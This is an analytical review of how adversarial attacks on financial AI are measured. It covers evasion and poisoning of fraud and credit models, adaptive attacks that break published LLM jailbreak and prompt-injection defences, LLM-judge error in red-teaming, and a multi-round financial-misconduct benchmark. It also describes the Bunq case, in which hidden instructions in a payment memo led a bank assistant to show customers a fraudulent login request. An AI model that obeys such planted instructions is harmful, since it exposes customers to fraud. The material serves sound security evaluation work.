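Projected gradient descent is normally stronger than the fast gradient sign method because it can change direction between steps. Here, its 40 steps gained almost nothing. Recall under the two attacks was identical for the logistic regression and the transformer, and differed by only 0.1 points for the neural network. The attacker had so few figures to change that one step in the right direction seems to have been enough.

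In the main results, the most damaging attack was DeepFool for two of the models and projected gradient descent for the neural network. But the paper's appendix, which averages a larger set of cross-validation runs, gives a different picture:

| Model | Recall, no attack | Recall under DeepFool, main results | Recall under DeepFool, wider average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
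| Neural network | 77.3% | 75.1% | 64.4% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 50.5% | 60.2% |

On the wider average, DeepFool was the most damaging attack for all three models. The neural network no longer looked much more resistant, which supports the suspicion that DeepFool had not worked properly on it in the main runs. The transformer also looked less fragile. A bank that ranked these models on the main results alone would have relied partly on chance.

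DeepFool also had an advantage because the study set no maximum size for its changes, whereas the gradient methods had to stay within a tenth of each range. The comparison therefore shows which attack did more harm as configured, but it doesn't show which would do more within the same budget.

### When a defended model does better under attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% attacked loans. For the transformer, recall on defaults was:

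| Attack used in training | No attack | Fast gradient sign method | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| Random corruption | 72.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 70.3% |
| DeepFool | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Mixture of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

The transformer trained on the fast gradient sign method had an AUC of 0.980 on loans altered by that attack and 0.901 on unaltered ones. An attack should not improve a model's performance, so this result suggests a problem with the test.

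The model had learned to recognise the attack's fixed shift, and the test made this especially easy. The models approved the same share of repaid loans with and without the gradient attacks, which indicates that the attacks altered only defaults. Every shifted application was therefore a default, so the shift identified defaults almost as well as a label would. This raised the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks defaults above repaid loans.

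This does not make the model secure, because applicants can submit an unaltered form or use a different attack. With DeepFool's changes, for instance, the model catches only 64.6% of defaults. If applicants can choose their method, the lowest figure in each row matters more than the highest. The transformer's lowest figure was slightly worse after training on random corruption (46.7%) than with no defence (50.5%).

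The mixture of attacks has the best minimum, 72.8%, and the researchers recommend it when a lender does not know which attack to expect. However, the mixture included every method later used in the test. The result shows that a model can learn to resist several known attacks at once, but not how it would handle a new one.

The paper also does not state which model the researchers used to compute the test attacks, but this can be inferred from the logistic regression results. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, so a change that lowers the risk score of one application lowers it for all of them. If the researchers had computed the gradient attack against the defended regression, no default could have received a higher risk score than before, and recall could not have risen. Recall rose from 71.0% to 86.8%, so unless the code has an error, they must have computed the attack against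 a different model, most likely the undefended one.

The defended regression therefore faced applicants who had practised on the old model and did not know about the new one. The same is probably true of the other two models. The test is useful for predicting what happens on the day a lender introduces a defence, but it is little help in predicting what happens after applicants adjust.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

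Nasr and colleagues trace the need for adaptive attacks to a decade of research on image classifiers, in which defences published at leading conferences repeatedly failed once someone adjusted simple, known attacks to target them. They argue that language-model researchers then forgot this lesson and went back to testing defences with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose methods and small computing budgets.

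In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the most promising kind of attack for each defence, tuned it and gave it ample computing power. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences.

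In one study, the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against two defences that rely on the wording of the model's instructions, while an adaptive search had success rates above 95%. The study also included a competition with more than 500 people, who found successful attacks in every scenario they attempted, including those where the fixed attacks had all failed.

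The developers' near-zero rates may have been accurate for the attacks they ran, but the developers mistakenly treated a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve as an upper limit. This mistake is especially likely with a fixed list of attacks, because a developer can block everything on the list without removing the underlying weakness.

The 90% figures are for an attacker with plenty of computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. A defence that fell to such an attacker may still stop a casual one. The researchers also warn against comparing the defences by these rates, because the tests used different benchmarks.

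Researchers disagree about how much the attacker in such a test should know. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the system works, as is usual in security research. Lunghi and colleagues accept this principle in general but argue that card fraudsters are unlikely to obtain a bank's trained model, which changes over time, on a scale that would matter. The first assumption suits a bank that wants to know whether a defence would survive a leak or a dishonest employee, but assuming that the attacker lacks the model is better for estimating what ordinary fraudsters can do now.

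No test of a defended fraud or credit model discussed here is as demanding as those on the language models. The closest is by Simonetto and colleagues, who trained credit models on examples from projected gradient descent and then attacked them with the stronger CAA. The success rate against TabTransformer fell from 89% to 5%, which is much better evidence that the defence works than a test with the training attack would have been. But CAA is a general-purpose method that nobody had adapted to this defence, so the 5% is another lower limit on the success rate.

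## Who decides that an attack succeeded: language models in finance

A red team that attacks a fraud classifier can count its successes automatically by checking whether each altered fraud scores below the threshold. A language-model assistant's answers have no such score, so a judge has to read them to decide whether an attack succeeded. If someone asks a bank's chatbot how to hide income from the tax authorities, it may refuse, explain the law, describe a loophole in general terms or give full instructions. Because red teams collect thousands of answers, the judge is usually another language model. The measured success rate therefore depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the assistant's behaviour.

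### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it counts as successful attacks, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it counts as successful. If the true success rate is a, a share a of the answers is harmful and the remaining 1 − a is harmless, so:

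expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

For system A, the calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. In 100 answers from A, the judge misses 12 harmful ones and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones. In 100 answers from B, it misses 5 and wrongly flags 15. The judge makes 20 mistakes in each case, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal that these mistakes lower A's measured rate and raise B's.

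Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 50% for A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 50% for B. To estimate the error rates, experts have to label a sample of answers from each system by hand. Using the same error rates for both systems can widen the false gap between them. With the average TPR of 0.83 and the average FPR of 0.23, the corrected rates would be 38% for A and 62% for B, and the gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

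The correction also increases uncertainty. If the 46% comes from 1,000 independent answers, its 95% confidence interval is about 3 points either way. Dividing by 0.60 widens that to about 5 points, and any uncertainty in the judge's error rates would widen it further.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If 1% of attacks on an assistant succeed and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected measured rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are false positives. If the developer then fixed every real weakness, the expected measured rate would still be 5%.

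### Judges that disagree

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the order of one attack's success rates on two older Anthropic models. A rule-based judge put the rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%. In the same study, both kinds of judge often mistook the distinctive safe responses of an earlier model, Claude 2.1, for harmful ones, an error they rarely made with other models.

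A judge's errors can also vary with the attack. Some attacks add strings of meaningless characters to a request, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that these may confuse the model into inventing an answer. Judges sometimes count invented answers as harmful, which would make the attack look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite evidence that language models favour their own output when judging, and that measured success rates fall as answers get longer. They think the judge's error rate may depend on length, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless.

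A more basic problem is that TPR and FPR have no meaning until someone defines a harmful answer. Two tax lawyers could disagree about whether a detailed explanation of offshore accounts is ordinary advice or help with evasion, and a judge's error rates would then depend on whose labels were used. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies seldom set out their criteria for success, and urge caution even about published figures for judge accuracy. A bank can reduce the problem by writing down what its assistant must not provide, with examples of borderline answers, before anyone starts labelling.

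### Requests that are not harmful

A test built on the wrong requests is flawed even if every response is judged correctly. Some of the 160 requests in the study by Chu and colleagues were harmless. Ten of the 160 concerned political activities. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for these ten on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took the rates as a sign that the models were breaking OpenAI's rules on political campaigning.

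Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time:

| If the model complies | Requests |
|---|---|
| Clear violation of the policy | 1 |
| Borderline | 7 |
| No violation | 2 |

Only one of these ten requests clearly violates the policy, so it can add at most 10 percentage points to the attack success rate. If a model refused that request and answered the other nine, the attack success rate would be 90%, even though the model had never clearly broken the policy. Llama 3 refused the request in the sample answers that Chu and colleagues published.

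Many of the requests were borderline because they asked whether the model could do something, such as write scripts for campaign calls, without giving the details it would need. A yes shows at most that the model would attempt the task. Llama 3 responded to one request for a candidate's policy proposals only by asking for more information. It is also debatable whether a generic answer counts as a violation, since OpenAI's rule referred to campaign material aimed at particular groups.

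The judge-error formula corrects for misread answers, so it cannot remove this bias. Someone has to check the requests against the policy and discard or rewrite the ones that do not fit. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against comparing success rates between categories, because nobody has made the requests equally difficult. A higher rate for tax evasion than for money laundering might mean only that the tax questions were easier to answer innocently. The comparison makes more sense if the requests are a fair sample of what users ask.

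### A test of financial misconduct

General lists of harmful requests rarely cover the misconduct that worries a bank. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, built a set of 989 requests for banking, financial services and insurance. Financial experts wrote the first requests and a language model helped to expand them. They cover seven areas:

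| Area | Examples | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Loan applications, insurance, accounting | 379 |
| Financial crime | Money laundering, sanctions and tax evasion | 201 |
| Cryptocurrency | Faulty contracts, abuse of trading protocols | 117 |
| Market abuse | Insider trading, manipulation | 89 |
| Unlicensed or improper advice | Conflicts of interest, exploiting vulnerable people | 85 |
| Discrimination and fair lending | Unequal treatment of borrowers | 59 |
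| Information integrity | False financial news | 59 |

The areas differ in size because the researchers wrote roughly 29 requests for each of 34 narrower topics, 13 of which concern fraud. A single success rate for the whole set is therefore weighted heavily toward fraud. A bank concerned mainly with discriminatory lending would need a separate rate for the 59 requests on that subject.

Dimino and colleagues tested nine models with publicly available weights, including a small one from Domyn, their employer. Three other language models classified each answer as a refusal, a safe alternative (such as advice on complying with the law) or a harmful disclosure. An attack counted as successful if at least two of the three chose harmful disclosure.

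A panel can reduce mistakes, but only if its members make different ones. If each of three judges independently flags 10% of harmless answers by mistake, two or more will wrongly flag the same answer 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel's false positive rate stays at 10%. Dimino and colleagues report no comparison with human experts, so the panel's error rates and the overlap between its members' mistakes are unknown. Five of the nine tested models and one judge belong to the Qwen family, and two tested models and another judge belong to the Nemotron family. These two judges may also have favoured models from their own families.

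The judges used a broad definition of harm. The paper describes a harmful disclosure as instructions that someone could act on, but the judges were told to include any answer that "directly answers or provides operational details". Their lowest severity level covers general information without specific steps. The judges also read the model's intermediate reasoning, so an attack could count as a success because of text that a bank's customer would never see.

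The models also ran under an instruction to act as a financial-crime investigator and former rogue trader who explains schemes without moral judgement. A bank would not give its customer assistant this role, and customers cannot normally set such instructions. The paper includes no run without the instruction, so the results do not show how much of the success came from it and how much from the requests. Outsiders also cannot easily check the requests, because the published examples are deliberately harmless versions.

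### More rounds of conversation

When a request did not produce a harmful disclosure, another language model acted as the attacker. It read the answer and the judges' explanations, then wrote a new request. The conversation continued for up to five rounds and stopped at the first success. These are the results for five of the nine models, with the setting that makes their word choice least random:

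| Model | Success rate, round 1 | Success rate by round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 95.9% |

Nemotron-3-Nano had the lowest rate of all nine models in round 1, but Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest by round 5. A bank that relied on one-question tests could therefore choose the model that fails sooner in a longer conversation.

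Part of the rise is automatic, because extra attempts can only add successes, including false ones. If the panel wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, independently in each round, it would record a false success within five rounds for about 23% of the requests that a model always handled safely. The attacker also received the judges' reasons, so it may partly have learned what they would flag. The paper has no baseline that simply repeats each request, which would have helped to separate the effect of extra attempts from the attacker's skill.

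The effect of randomness was much smaller. When Dimino and colleagues moved from the least random setting they tested to the most random, the first-round success rate rose by less than 3 points for seven of the nine models. It rose by 3.4 points for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and fell by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B.

### The Risk-Adjusted Harm Score

A plain success rate treats a vague remark about tax evasion and a complete plan for it as equal. Dimino and colleagues' alternative, the Risk-Adjusted Harm Score, gives each answer a number and averages the results. With the weights they chose, the number for one answer is:

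score = 0.5 × S − 0.5 × H × w × (1 − 0.2 × d) − 0.1 × E

S is the share of judges who called the answer a safe alternative, and H is the share who called it harmful. The severity, w, is one third for low, two thirds for medium and 1 for high, averaged over the judges who called the answer harmful. The share of judges who noticed a legal or ethical disclaimer is d. E measures disagreement between the judges, from 0 if all three give the same verdict to 1 if each gives a different one. Higher scores are better:

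| Verdict on one answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Safe alternative, unanimous | +0.50 |
| Refusal, unanimous | 0 |
| Harmful, low severity, unanimous | −0.17 |
| Harmful, high severity, two judges; refusal, one judge | −0.39 |
| Harmful, high severity, unanimous, with disclaimer | −0.40 |
| Harmful, high severity, unanimous | −0.50 |

Dimino and colleagues say scores range from −0.6 to 0.5, but no answer can score below −0.5, because the judges cannot all call an answer harmful and also disagree. In round 1, at the least random setting, all nine models scored between −0.339 and −0.211.

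The score is most useful when almost every attack succeeds. By round 5, eight of the nine models had success rates between 95.9% and 99.5%, which hardly distinguishes them, but their scores ranged from −0.266 to −0.363. Nemotron-3-Nano scored slightly better than Qwen3-30B-A3B (−0.266 against −0.271), although its success rate was almost 16 points higher. Its harmful answers were probably milder on average, or more often carried disclaimers or divided the judges, but the score alone does not show which.

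A smaller reversal appeared in round 1. Qwen3-8B had a lower success rate than Qwen3-32B, 86.7% against 88.5%, but a worse score, −0.324 against −0.309. Changing about 15 of the 989 answers from unanimous high-severity harm to unanimous safe alternatives would close the gap in scores. With the most random setting, the two models had identical scores.

The paper also concludes that longer conversations make disclosures more severe, because scores fell from round to round. But more disclosures would lower scores even if severity stayed the same. Between rounds 1 and 5, Nemotron-3-Nano's success rate rose by 42.6 points and its score fell by 0.055, or about 0.13 for each new success. Replacing a unanimous refusal with a unanimous high-severity disclosure would lower the score by 0.50, and even a low-severity one would lower it by 0.17. The later disclosures may therefore have been milder than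 the early ones, unless the answers they replaced already had poor scores. Reporting the average severity of successful attacks separately would show whether severity rose or fell.

The weights are judgements. They count one high-severity disclosure as equal to three low-severity ones, and they lower the harm score by a fifth for a disclaimer, although someone planning a fraud can ignore it. Severity depends on how detailed the instructions are and on the impact the judges expect, so the score does not estimate how often anyone would use the instructions.

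A model that refused all 100 harmful requests would score 0. Because the score rewards safe alternatives, a model that gave 50 detailed criminal plans and 50 pieces of good compliance advice would also score 0, even though attacks on it succeeded 50% of the time. A bank that uses the score should therefore report the success rate beside it, along with the number of disclosures at each level of severity. It should also check whether its conclusions hold under other reasonable weights, since Dimino and colleagues report results for only one set.

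### When the assistant can act

Judging becomes easier if the attacker wants the assistant to do something, such as send a file or make a payment, because a program can check whether it happened. This is often the aim of prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports prompt-injection results by number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios, some of which involved unintended financial transactions:

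| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 seems to rest on only five successes in 7,124 runs. Even if every run were independent, the true rate could be between about 0.03% and 0.16%.

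Anthropic also reports tests with attacks that Gray Swan's software had refined on earlier Claude models, and a browser test of its own. For Fable 5.1, the results were:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success, extra safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
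| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In the computer-use test, the same two successes amount to 0.07% of attempts and 14% of scenarios. The coding results are also far worse than on the fixed benchmark, where the success rate for coding was 0.3% after 15 attempts. Anthropic calls the threat model in the 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and real attackers would risk detection by making so many attempts.

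In the browser test, a program checked whether each injection had worked, so nobody had to interpret an answer. But this check doesn't show which model produced the result. Fable 5.1's safeguards pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled about 95% of the requests in the first coding test. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore a fair measure of the product users would get without the extra safeguards, but it is almost no evidence about the new model alone.

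An attack's success rate depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding test, none of the attacks succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A bank that planned to let an assistant operate its internal software would have learned little from the coding test.

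Such figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September results already apply to an earlier model.

### One success at a bank

A bank can learn that it has a problem without measuring an attack success rate. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a flaw that their security firm, Blue41, found at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Bunq's assistant answered questions about recent transactions by reading the payment records, which include text written by the sender. The testers sent a very small payment with hidden instructions in that text. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant in the bank's own app showed a fraudulent request to log in again.

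This was a controlled demonstration, and the account comes from the firm that carried it out, which has an interest in promoting its work. The account gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. The demonstration still shows that an outsider could reach a customer through a channel the customer trusts, despite Bunq's existing filters. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their conditions for comparing rates because it involves no comparison.

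Even a low success rate would have been serious, because the attack was cheap and an attacker could have repeated it across many accounts. If it worked on one customer in a thousand, sending it to a million customers would produce about a thousand fraudulent login requests. So Bunq had good reason to fix the flaw without first measuring how often the attack worked.

A success rate becomes useful again when someone has to judge whether a fix worked. Vissers and Van hamme report that they and the bank confirmed the fix worked, but do not say how many attacks they tried against it. Even if 20 independent attempts had all failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

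## From a success rate to money lost

An attack success rate counts every fraud that gets past the model equally, but some frauds cost a bank far more than others. Suppose that 540 of the 900 frauds the red team altered in the running example were for €50 each, and the other 360 were for €1,000 each. An attack that gets only the 540 small frauds past the model has a success rate of 60% and costs the bank €27,000. An attack that gets all 360 large frauds and 180 small ones past it has the same success rate but costs the bank €369,000.

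Severity scores deal with a similar problem in language models by giving worse answers more weight. For fraud, the obvious weight is money. The 900 frauds were worth €387,000 in total, so 7% of the money was lost in one attack and 95% in the other.

### Small thefts and large ones

The main evidence on this point comes from Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020). *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* simulated thefts from online bank accounts. A banking group gave the researchers two sets of real transfers, about 549,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. These contained no known frauds, so the researchers worked with fraud experts to add synthetic ones, about 1% of the total. They attacked five machine-learning models that they had trained themselves and a sixth detector, Banksealer, that the bank was using.

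The simulated attacker controlled the victims' accounts, could see their recent transfers, and had trained a substitute detector to imitate the bank's. The attacker planned 1,600 thefts and submitted only those that the substitute accepted. There were three strategies:

| Strategy | Victims | Planned thefts per victim | Amount per theft | Total planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small thefts | 80 | 20 | €2,500 | €4 million |
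| Medium thefts | 160 | 10 | €10,000 | €16 million |
| Large thefts | 320 | 5 | €15,000 | €24 million |

The paper describes the three strategies as aiming for the same total, but its own figures differ by a factor of six.

Carminati and colleagues used four measures. The injection rate is the share of planned thefts that the attacker submits. The evasion rate is the share of submitted thefts that the bank's detector lets pass, so it is an attack success rate per theft. The attack detection rate is the share of victims for whom the bank detects at least one theft. Money stolen is the total that the bank loses.

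The random forest was 99.7% accurate in validation and caught 96% of the ordinary synthetic frauds. These are its results against a black-box attacker, who had trained the substitute on the older dataset:

| Random forest, black-box attacker | Small thefts | Medium thefts | Large thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection rate | 58.5% | 49.6% | 69.7% |
| Evasion rate | 63% | 60% | 62% |
| Attack detection rate | 93% | 84% | 68% |
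| Money stolen | €0.65 million | €2.72 million | €8.08 million |

The evasion rate is nearly the same for small and large thefts, but the large thefts caused twelve times the loss. This is partly because the attacker planned to steal more. The attacker also stole about twice as large a share of the planned total, 34% with large thefts compared with 16% with small ones.

The evasion rate also does not explain how losses differed between detectors. The active-learning detector, which learns from analysts' feedback, let 84% of large thefts pass and Banksealer let 75% pass, but the bank lost almost the same amount with each, €11.8 million and €11.7 million.

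These sums are losses from a simulated campaign, which used synthetic frauds and data from a single banking group. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that criminals would struggle to obtain a suitable set of bank transfers. The detectors are also old now. The relation between the measures is more likely than the amounts to hold at other banks.

### Why the rates do not multiply to the loss

A reader might expect to get the loss by multiplying the planned thefts by the injection rate, the evasion rate and the amount per theft. For small thefts this gives:

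1,600 × 58.5% × 63% × €2,500 = €1.47 million

The reported loss is less than half of that. For large thefts, the same calculation gives €10.4 million, but the reported loss is €8.08 million. The two figures match when the detector catches nothing. For instance, the logistic regression missed every small theft the attacker submitted, and both figures are about €2.3 million.

The most likely explanation is that the bank freezes an account once it detects a theft, so later thefts from that victim bring in nothing even if the detector would have missed them. The 2020 paper does not mention such a rule, but *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), a later study by some of the same researchers, states that a detection puts the account on hold and ends the attack on that victim.

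A rough calculation fits this explanation. Suppose that the bank freezes accounts in this way and that every submitted theft is equally likely to be detected, independently of the others:

| Estimate of money stolen | Small thefts | Large thefts |
|---|---|---|
| No freezing | €1.47 million | €10.4 million |
| Freezing, with equal and independent chances | €0.34 million | €6.4 million |
| Reported | €0.65 million | €8.08 million |

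The reported losses fall between the two estimates, as one would expect if thefts from some victims are much easier to hide than thefts from others. The attacker could then empty a few accounts without interruption. Averaging the evasion rate over victims may also contribute to the difference. If the victims with the most submitted thefts had the lowest evasion rates, the simple product would overstate the loss even without freezing.

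Freezing also helps explain the twelvefold difference. Each large theft is worth six times as much as a small one, and the attacker submitted about 1.2 times as many large thefts as small ones. The attacker kept 78% of the simple product for large thefts and 44% for small ones, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. An attacker who needs 20 thefts to finish with a victim gives the bank many more chances to freeze the account than one who needs five.

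The paper's formula for the attack detection rate does not match its description of the rate. The formula divides the number of detected thefts by the number of victims, which for small thefts would give about 430%. The reported 93% makes sense only as the share of victims for whom the bank detected something, so the results appear to follow the description.

Paladini and colleagues found further cases in which the evasion rate and the loss disagree. Their attacker stole from 30 victims over two months while the bank regularly retrained its detector. Thefts that passed went into the training data as genuine transfers, so this was a poisoning attack as well as an evasion attack. A greedy attacker raised the amounts quickly, and a conservative one raised them slowly:

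| Detector and strategy, black-box attacker | Evasion rate | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, greedy | 70.4% | €264,530 |
| XGBoost, conservative | 69.9% | €146,790 |
| Random forest, greedy | 49.2% | €65,107 |
| Random forest, conservative | 61.9% | €41,995 |

The greedy attacker stole 80% more than the other strategy against XGBoost at almost the same evasion rate, and it also stole more against the random forest despite a lower evasion rate. A bank that ranked the two strategies by success rate would have prepared for the less costly one. The amounts are averages of only three runs, so small differences mean little.

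Romeo's master's thesis, *Improving poisoning attacks against banking fraud detection systems* (2022), reports a more extreme case. An improved attack stole up to about 84 times as much money as the existing one, although the bank was more likely to detect its thefts.

### What the attacker knew

Carminati and colleagues repeated their tests with attackers who knew more about the detector. For the random forest, the results were:

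| Attacker's knowledge | Evasion, small thefts | Stolen, small thefts | Injection, large thefts | Evasion, large thefts | Stolen, large thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | 63% | €0.65m | 69.7% | 62% | €8.08m |
| Its training data | 57% | €0.54m | 59.7% | 59% | €6.33m |
| How it computes its features | 65% | €0.70m | 68.6% | 65% | €8.27m |
| Everything | 100% | €1.58m | 32.2% | 100% | €7.70m |

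Partial knowledge made little difference here, and the researchers conclude the same about the detectors in general. Complete knowledge raised the evasion rate to 100% against all six detectors with every strategy, because the attacker could try each theft on an exact copy of the detector and drop any that the copy caught.

Yet the loss from large thefts fell, from €8.08 million to €7.70 million. The fully informed attacker submitted only 32% of the planned thefts, because the random forest would have caught the rest. About 513 of the 1,600 planned thefts succeeded, compared with about 539 for the attacker who knew nothing about the detector. The evasion rate doesn't reflect this drop because it is calculated only over submitted thefts.

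The same thing happened with two other detectors. Against Banksealer, the attacker with full knowledge stole €5.3 million in large thefts, less than half of what the black-box attacker stole. The loss under full knowledge therefore cannot be an upper bound on what a bank could lose, although Carminati and colleagues treat it as one. Their fully informed attacker avoided all risk of detection, but it could have submitted some riskier thefts too. As with success rates, the loss from a tested attack is only a lower limit on the loss from the best one.

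### An expression for expected loss

A general expression for a bank's expected loss over a period, such as a month, is:

expected loss = (attempts × success rate × average amount per success) − amount blocked − amount recovered

Suppose that fraudsters make 900 attempts in a month, 60% get past the model, and those 540 payments average €200, for a total of €108,000. If analysts stop 90 of them before the money leaves, they save €18,000. If the bank then recovers a tenth of the remaining €90,000, its expected loss is €81,000.

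It is easy to subtract the same money twice with this expression. If the success rate already counts payments that analysts stopped as failed attacks, as a rate measured against the whole bank does, the amount blocked must exclude them.

The other mistake is to use the average amount of all attempts instead of only the successful ones. In the example with €50 and €1,000 frauds, the average attempt is worth €430, which would give an estimated loss of about €232,000 for either attack. The actual losses are €27,000 and €369,000, because the successful frauds average €50 in the first attack and €683 in the second.

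When a detection ends the attack on a victim, as in the studies above, the number of attempts also depends on the success rate. It is then simpler to multiply the expected loss per victim by the number of victims.

### How often anyone attacks

A red team decides how many attacks to run, so its test contains no information about how many real attackers there will be. A bank has to estimate that number from its own incomplete fraud records or from assumptions.

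The result can depend almost entirely on those assumptions. *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026) describes a way for customers to keep cashback on purchases that the shop has refunded. It projects the annual loss by multiplying the number of users by the share who abuse the flaw and by $600, which assumes that every abuser reaches a $50 limit each month. With 10 million users, the projected loss is $6 million if one user in a thousand abuses the flaw and $60 million if one in a hundred does. The paper states that it has no data on the number of users or the share who abuse the flaw, and that the projection only illustrates how sensitive the loss is to them.

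Industry totals do not separate out the losses caused by adversarial attacks on models. Zeng and colleagues cite global card-fraud losses of $33.41 billion in 2024, but that figure includes fraud by people who did not try to fool a model.

### What an attack costs the attacker

The number of attempts depends partly on whether they are profitable. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) define an attacker's profit as the gain from a successful attack minus the cost of carrying it out. They argue that the usual limits on the size of changes mean little for financial records. For example, it is unclear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change, but the cost of switching can be measured.

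They tested this on a public dataset of about 600,000 online payments. The attacker could change the type of card, the email domain and the type of device, each at an estimated cost. They also tested detectors of automated Twitter accounts, where the attacker could buy older accounts, likes and retweets. Averaged over three models, the success rates were:

| Limit on the attacker's spending | Online payments | Twitter accounts |
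|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 87% |
| No more than the attack would earn | 56% | 22% |

Nearly a fifth of the successful attacks for payments, and three quarters of those for Twitter accounts, would have cost the attacker more than they brought in. A test without a spending limit can therefore count many attacks that nobody trying to make money would carry out.

The average profit from a successful payment fraud ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. These amounts depend on the researchers' price estimates, and a criminal who already owns several phones and stolen cards would pay less. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower limit on the attacker's costs. A model that resists attackers with those costs will also resist anyone who pays more.

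The attacker's costs affect how many people attack and which payments they choose, but they do not reduce the bank's loss on a successful fraud. Kireev and colleagues also found that training a model to resist all attacks equally can make it more vulnerable to attackers who pursue the most valuable ones. Such training could lower the success rate and raise the loss.

An attacker also has to consider the risk of being caught. Against the random forest, Carminati and colleagues' black-box attacker had a 7% chance of completing a series of small thefts from one victim unnoticed, and a 32% chance with large thefts. They conclude that the method would be a poor choice for a real criminal. That may be true of someone who acts in person, but less so of a gang that works from abroad through other people's accounts.

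### What the bank blocks or recovers

Recovery varies widely between payment systems. Financial institutions estimate that they recover less than 25% of their fraud losses, according to Paladini and colleagues. Recovery is even harder with instant payments, because a thief can move the money on within minutes. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, returned only 9% of the value of accepted fraud claims through its official recovery scheme in 2025. More than half of the value could not be recovered because the receiving account no longer held enough money.

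Zeimarani and colleagues built a simulator of Pix from central bank data to study what happens between a fraud and the final loss. It models ordinary fraud, in which thieves don't try to fool the detection model. When banks did nothing to stop payments, victims lost about 79% of the stolen value for good. When a model scored each payment, and the banks blocked the riskiest and sent other suspicious ones to analysts, the loss fell to about 12%. The researchers warn that these loss levels are optimistic. The simulation assumes every bank applies the same rule, and that rule also stops thieves from moving stolen money between accounts.

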